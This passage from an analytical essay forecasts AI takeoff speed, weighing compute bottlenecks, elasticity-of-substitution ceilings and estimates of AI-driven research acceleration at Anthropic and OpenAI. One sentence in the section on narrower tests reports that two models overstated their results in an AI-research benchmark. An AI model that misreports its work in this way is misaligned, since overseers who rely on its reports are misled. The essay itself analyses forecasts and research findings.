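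| Labour and research compute matter about equally in finding better algorithms | Researchers work 4 to 9 times as fast | Assumed exponents of one half |
| Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner | Researchers now work about 10 times as fast | Judgement |

The first step works because growth rates add when quantities multiply. Suppose effective compute used to grow by 2 units a year on a logarithmic scale, with 1 unit from more training compute and 1 from better algorithms. If total growth doubles to 4 and training compute still supplies 1, algorithms must supply 3, three times their earlier rate. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of past growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it is due to AI.

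The multiplication is true by definition, but the step also requires benchmark scores to rise by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, because METR measured scores rather than effective compute.

In the second step, the rate at which a laboratory finds better algorithms is

rate = labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute stays on its usual path, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute has two-thirds of the weight, which gives labour an exponent of one-third instead of one-half and raises the requirement to 8 to 27 times as much labour.

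The formula also has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, so it contains no ceiling. The calculation isn't evidence against a ceiling, because a sceptic who believes in one has already rejected the formula.

The third step is the least certain. Before AI helped much, more staff and more chips each year made up for ideas getting harder to find. Sustaining a faster pace requires research effort to grow faster, and since hiring hasn't sped up to match, AI has to provide the rest. Cotra puts the current gain from AI at "maybe" tenfold and says substantially more or less is plausible.

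A rough calculation gives a wide range for the necessary gain in labour. Suppose the old pace required research inputs to triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, inputs have to grow about 16-fold a year. The necessary gain in labour starts at a factor of 2.5², or about 6. If AI has to supply all the extra growth in inputs, that factor rises to about 14 after three months and 32 after six.

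As a check, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Their agreement with the calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation could have produced any speedup from about 4 to 30 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The tenfold gain Cotra has in mind is researchers doing everything ten times faster, as if they lived through ten days for each day outside the company. That is worth far more than having ten times as many staff. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defined the gain in nearly the same way, with meetings included, and thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models at that time provided even a fourfold gain.

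Cotra argues that if the gain really is tenfold and keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that little of the speedup came from adding chips.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) challenges that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that researchers who have become faster produce more ideas to test, which makes each extra chip for experiments more valuable. A company in that position would want to increase its research compute in proportion. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

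Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's that resembles the one in Cotra's second step:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour three times as productive while research compute stays on its old path, progress becomes 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. If research compute also triples, the pace rises by another factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, making progress three times as fast overall. Measured in logarithms, labour supplies 55% of the combined gain and compute 45%. METR attributes 80% of the speedup to AI. If that 80% includes both gains, labour alone accounts for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, of the speedup. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half, and adds that the result does not depend on this particular equation.

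Growth in research compute would also undo most of Cotra's second step. If compute and labour rise together, labour has to become only 2 to 3 times as productive, rather than 4 to 9 times, for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic devoted more chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, it is fair to call the whole gain an effect of AI. But software-only acceleration has to happen without extra chips, so judging whether it is possible requires separating the gain from faster researchers from the gain from more chips. Tadepalli also concludes that rules restricting research compute would slow AI progress more than one would expect from METR's 80%.

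People who have studied the assessment disagree about whether Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that labour accelerated but compute growth did not. Tadepalli's argument about incentives is persuasive, but a company that wants more chips may not be able to get them. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing yearly figures for its research compute.

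### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmark scores reflect several stages of training. Pretraining loss measures only the first, in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If loss falls faster, the change in reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects at Anthropic therefore can't be the cause.

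In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

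Under the usual equations, the fall in loss should have slowed. If computing power grows at a steady exponential rate, each year removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, and so a smaller amount. The fall accelerated instead, which is strong evidence against predictions that pretraining would stall by 2026 for lack of text or ideas.

The jump is weaker evidence about what happens at fixed compute, because OpenAI's compute was not fixed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump can mostly be explained from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then it also had far more chips than it had used for earlier pretraining. Human researchers working at an ordinary pace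 could have produced the same bend in the curve if their results all went into a large training run at the same time and OpenAI then scaled up further.

gw presents this as the explanation to beat rather than an established fact. It is a good candidate, since it accounts for both the flat years and the timing of the bend. It also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog of ideas and chips, the fall in loss should slow down again, and a few more models should be enough to show whether it does.

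The measures also disagree, since Epoch's index shows no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR suggested in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it would be a mistake to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold speedup in AI progress.

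### Narrower tests

Company-wide trends combine everything a laboratory does, so it helps to look at what AI contributes to a single piece of research.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not been exposed to. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are hard to interpret.

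This result supports the argument from human tasks and fits METR's finding that AI did not yet make major contributions to the core of model training without help. It gives less support to the compute argument, because humans had found a much better method that the models missed even with a sizeable budget for experiments. But the test covered only one target method and two uncontaminated models, so it can't show how quickly the gap is closing.

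Results are better when people and AI work together on something easy to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

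The random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than asking engineers how productive they feel. The experiment compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be considerably larger. But making a script faster is close to the ideal task for AI, because timing the script immediately shows whether a change worked. The same model achieved only 2% of the gain in Epoch AI's test, so either result alone would give a forecaster a badly distorted picture of AI research.

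Outside the laboratories, faster research should eventually lead to more discoveries. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR collected all the public data it could find and looked for changes in slope. Discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, although these are harder to count. Discovery of optimizations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

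Optimizations are the closest of the three to AI research, so the last result supports the sceptic's view. But AI companies have good reason to keep their best optimizations secret, as the note acknowledges, while people who find security flaws often publish them. The data would therefore look the same if optimization had sped up enormously inside a few companies.

### Which ceilings still fit?

Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour provides more total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. If progress has become faster, at least one of these links must be stronger than people thought. A sceptic who doubts that AI labour caused the speedup should conclude that the third link is stronger, with research effort producing more progress than expected, as it may have done when reinforcement learning began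 to work well. That conclusion also gives some support to the case for a fast takeoff.

Compute might limit the second link. Davidson thinks a twofold speedup from labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, according to which faster growth in one input makes almost no difference unless the other input also grows faster. Davidson thinks weaker views are still plausible, and that compute could still become a bottleneck later. The CES formula can be used to specify more precisely which of these weaker views remain.

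The table shows how much more productive labour must have become for algorithms to improve two or three times as fast, as in Cotra's first step. These figures hold if research compute stayed on its previous trend, and if labour and compute began in balance with equal weight.

| σ | Ceiling | Labour gain needed for twice the pace | Labour gain needed for three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | Impossible | Impossible |
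| 0.5 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 7.5 times | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5.4 times | 26 times |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4.6 times | 14 times |
| 1 | None | 4 times | 9 times |

Taken at face value, METR's main estimate would exclude the first two rows. But under the lower estimate for all developers, overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of that progress, they are now improving 1.8 times as fast. This is possible with σ at 0.5 and requires a ninefold gain in labour. The staff's own estimate of a twelvefold gain fits this slower speedup with a low ceiling about as well as it fits Cotra's faster speedup with no ceiling.

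Even a σ of 0.3 could be consistent with the measured progress if Tadepalli is right about research compute. The ceiling of 1.35 rises in proportion to the number of chips. A pace of 1.8 is a third above that ceiling, so it would be possible if Anthropic's research compute were somewhat more than a third above its old path. The main estimate implies a pace of 2.8, which would require research compute a little over twice that of the old path.

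The evidence weakens one claim most, which is that friction would cancel AI's contribution and leave the pace of progress roughly where it was. That claim needed no formula, and it can now be true only if the acceleration at Anthropic is an illusion or has little to do with AI. Either is possible, given the redactions and nostalgebraist's objection, but METR's judgement, the randomised pilot and the growing share of work that AI completes all count against the claim. But data that stop at a twofold speedup can't distinguish a ceiling of five from a ceiling of fifty, because progress so far would look much the same under both.

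No laboratory has tried to make progress with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept adding computing power throughout the periods these measurements cover.

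## Turning a bottleneck argument into a forecast

No laboratory has tried to make progress on a fixed number of chips, so nobody can tell from the data how high the compute ceiling is. To turn "compute will cap progress" into a forecast, someone has to list several possible ceilings, give each a probability, and estimate how long each would last.

The forecast also needs a question with a checkable answer. METR (2025) asked forecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018. That question has a clear threshold (three times the earlier pace) and a deadline. But effective compute includes growth in the number of chips, so a "yes" would be weak evidence about progress with a fixed number of chips.

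The example below uses a narrower question. In the first year after AI takes over all the research at a leading laboratory, and with no new chips, will AI software at some point improve at least three times as fast as before?

### Four possible ceilings

Suppose a forecaster thinks the elasticity of substitution (σ) is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9. If research compute and cognitive labour have equal weight, the CES formula gives ceilings on research input of about 1.35, 2, 16 and 512 times the starting level. The ceiling is therefore as likely to be 2 or lower as it is to be 16 or higher. The median lies somewhere between those two values, and four cases are too few to place it more exactly.

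The mean ceiling is about 133, but this is misleading because the highest case contributes 128 of it. Raising σ in that case from 0.9 to 0.92, a smaller difference than anyone can measure, would increase the mean to about 730 and leave the median unchanged. The order of the calculation also matters. Averaging the four values of σ first gives 0.625, which implies a ceiling of only 3.2.

A laboratory would also never get near the highest ceiling. With σ at 0.9, cognitive labour must grow about 7 billionfold before research input reaches half its ceiling. Going from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions is closer to a thousandfold increase. With that increase, the mean research input across the four cases is about 7.

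### From research input to the pace of progress

The pace of progress is proportional to research input raised to the power λ, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, sets λ at 0.6. The table applies that value to a thousandfold increase in labour.

| σ | Ceiling on research input | Research input reached | Pace of software progress | Pace of all AI progress, with no new chips |
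|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.2 times | 0.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 times | 0.8 times |
| 0.8 | 16 | 8.3 | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 512 | 17 | 5.4 times | 2.7 times |

The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. If the number of chips stops growing, the half from compute disappears. Software would then have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace, and in two of the four cases it doesn't.

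Software progress passes three times its old pace in the other two cases, so the forecast is 50%. It would also be 50% with λ at 1. But for a fivefold pace, the forecast would be 25% with λ at 0.6 and 50% with λ at 1. A λ of 0.6 may be too low here, because AI researchers would be faster as well as more numerous, and a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

These are starting speeds. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, the pace halves with every four doublings of software quality unless research input grows, because ideas get harder to find. When σ is 0.3 or 0.5, research input has already reached its ceiling, so progress would speed up once and then slow down until the laboratory got more chips.

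### If there is no ceiling, or the ceiling moves

Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. Suppose the forecaster adds this as a fifth case and gives each case a 20% chance. In the new case, a thousand times the labour raises research input 330-fold and makes software improve about 32 times as fast.

The chance of a threefold pace rises from 50% to 60%, and the chance of a tenfold pace rises from zero to 20%. The mean ceiling is now infinite, while the median is 16. The weight on σ above 1 therefore matters a lot to anyone worried about an extreme takeoff, and forecasters should state it.

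The ceiling could also move during the year. In the original four cases, suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers soon learn to get four times as much from each hour of chip time, which has the same effect as having four times as many chips. If σ is 0.5, the pace of software progress rises from 1.5 to about 3.5, which is enough to change the answer, but if σ is 0.3, it reaches only 2.7. The discovery changes the result in one of the four cases, so the overall probability rises by a quarter of 20%, from 50% to 55%. A discovery in the eleventh month would add much less to the year's progress.

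A forecast covering several years has to include new chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a ceiling of 2 times the old pace of research rises to 5.2 times after one year and 35 times after three. Part of that growth would only make up for ideas getting harder to find, as it does now. Even so, a claim that compute will hold AI research to twice its old pace could be right for the first few months and badly wrong by the third year.

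All of these probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the research, so they have to be multiplied by the chance that this happens. People who quote takeoff probabilities often leave out this step. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about twice his previous estimate. Multiplying 30% by 55% gives roughly a 16% chance that full automation arrives by then and that, within a year of it, software could improve three times as fast even without new chips.

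### What the economic record adds

Economists' estimates of the NAIRU and potential output were wrong in both directions, which is a reason to widen a forecast. For example, a forecaster who began with two cases, σ at 0.5 and 0.8, might add 0.3 and 0.9 after reading about those estimates.

The chance of a threefold pace stays at 50%, but extreme results become more likely. The chance that software progress speeds up by less than 1.3 times rises from zero to 25%, and so does the chance that it speeds up more than fivefold.

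However, the mean ceiling rises from 9 to 133, even though the forecaster extended the range of σ further down (by 0.2) than up (by 0.1). The history of economics only made the forecaster less certain, but someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that it supports a faster takeoff. The forecaster would need evidence about AI research itself to move the middle of the forecast.

### Davidson's estimate from April 2025

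In a note for Forethought, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this would fit at least five years of progress into less than one. Davidson called the numbers very tentative.

The estimate relies mainly on Davidson's judgement that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. A sceptic disputes that judgement, and Davidson acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

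The note also treats research input and the pace of progress as the same thing, which amounts to setting λ to 1. At the bottom of Davidson's preferred range for σ, about 0.83, the maximum speed is 32 times today's. With the λ of 0.6 from the later paper, it would be 8 times today's.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate from August 2025

Four months later, Davidson and Houlden simulated the feedback loop after full automation. They found about a 60% chance (57% before rounding) that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance (18% before rounding) that it would compress more than ten years. They held the number of chips fixed, so three years of AI progress in this model requires six years of software progress.

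| Input | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Data on image recognition, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |
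| Gain in pace from each doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 to 0.6 doublings, median 0.3 | Judgement |

The initial speedup almost determines the result. Fitting six years of software progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast on average, and fitting in ten years of overall progress requires it to improve 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden give each doubling of the initial speedup between 2 and 32 equal probability, which puts 60% of the probability above 6 and 17% above 20. These figures are close to their final results. Over a single year, the simulations in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows seem to roughly cancel out.

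The evidence for the initial speedup is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if each human researcher were replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and imply a typical software speedup of about 10. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the figure was 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

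The estimate of r starts at 1.4, from data on image recognition. Davidson and Houlden double it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it again to allow for improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 1.2 because the chips are fixed, because some past inventions only worked on ever larger hardware, and because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. But the toy experiments they gave the most weight suggested a factor of 1.7 rather than 2 for the first adjustment. Changing only that factor lowers r to about 1.0, the point at which progress stops accelerating.

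On bottlenecks, the main weakness of Davidson and Houlden's model is that it sets σ at exactly 1, so compute never imposes a ceiling. A σ of 0.5 would limit the initial speedup to twofold, the bottom of their range. In the worked example with λ at 0.6, software could improve six times as fast only if σ were 0.9. The four cases therefore give at most a 25% chance of three years of progress in one year, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 60%.

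Other critics object that the equations and simulations make guesses look like measurements. For example, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a learning algorithm fundamentally better than the brain's might be 3 to 30 times as efficient, but they have no argument against 300. They say in the paper not to trust the exact numbers, and Davidson has agreed that the true uncertainty is probably larger. Greater uncertainty would make the most extreme takeoffs more likely, so this criticism doesn't necessarily favour the sceptic.

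With an eightfold speedup, software quality would double about every 11 days. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord criticises models of this kind for neglecting how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with retraining and got almost the same results. But that version assumes that a laboratory can halve its training time whenever software progress doubles in speed, which is the point in dispute.

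### Two other methods

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* relies less on r. It estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, and how much AI would shorten that time. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

Tadepalli found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations when the inputs varied over ranges meant to cover the published evidence, but warns that this figure is not a probability. The share was zero when efficiency gains were in the slowest fifth and 85% when they were in the fastest fifth.

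In Tadepalli's model, σ measures how well research tasks can replace one another, and it accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in the results. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so that small share doesn't show that bottlenecks in general matter little.

### Common errors

The same few mistakes appear on both sides of the debate.

| Error | How it shows | What the argument needs |
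|---|---|---|
| A cap with no number | The wording would fit a twofold cap as well as a hundredfold one | A range for the pace of progress |
| An identity presented as a forecast | The main step would be true whatever happened | An estimate of the quantity that the identity leaves open |
| A parameter measured under conditions that are about to end | The data come from factories, or from years when the number of chips was growing fast | A wider range, and a reason to expect the parameter to rise or fall |
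| "Another bottleneck will appear" | Slow progress confirms the claim, and fast progress only postpones it | A named bottleneck, a probability and a deadline |
| "Limits always move" | The examples took decades, but the forecast covers a year or two | The time the limit needs to move |

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert appeals to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This may well be true, but without a number it is compatible with almost any takeoff speed. Transformer reports Tom Reed's view that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, but even a one-week delay would make that true. Reed's guess of several years is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. In the same article, Davidson replies that "the market economy will find a way", a reply that includes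 no date.

### A sceptical argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* includes a quantitative bottleneck argument. Using a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, it concludes that software-only acceleration would die out before AI became ten times as efficient. It also acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

Davidson was not sure where the tenfold limit came from, but the CES formula roughly supports it. If chips and labour start in balance with equal weight, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to research input. Once labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.27%. By then, an r that started at 1.2 would have fallen to about 0.65, so progress would already be slowing. Even an r that started at 1.9 would have fallen to about 1.0.

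So the argument includes a numerical estimate and isn't just an identity. Its main error is the third in the table, because it takes its σ from factories. The argument also concerns how long progress would keep *accelerating*, not how fast it would be. With σ at 0.7, λ at 0.6 and a thousand times the labour, software would still initially improve about 2.5 times as fast as before. A better version would forecast a speedup of about 2.5 times in the first year without new chips, with a range from 1.2 to more than 5 because σ is so uncertain.

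### An explosive argument

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. This forecast avoids the first error because it gives the size of the speedup and the period in which it would happen. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of r come from years of rapid growth in computing power, so the forecast makes the third error.

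The calculation also depends on the condition that no other bottleneck emerges. Like the opposite claim, that another bottleneck will appear, this makes the prediction hard to disprove, because if progress turned out to be slow, someone could always say that a bottleneck had emerged. The condition is reasonable in a calculation, but a forecast has to include the probability that it holds.

The worked example gives a rough forecast. With λ at 0.6, research input has to rise 46-fold for software to improve ten times as fast. Of the four cases, only the one with σ at 0.9 allows this, and it would take about 43,000 times the original labour. The chance of a tenfold pace without new chips is therefore at most 25% after full automation. With Greenblatt's estimate of just under 30% for full automation by the end of 2028, the chance that both happen is at most about 7%. Adding the fifth case, in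 which σ is 2.58, raises these limits to 40% and about 12%.
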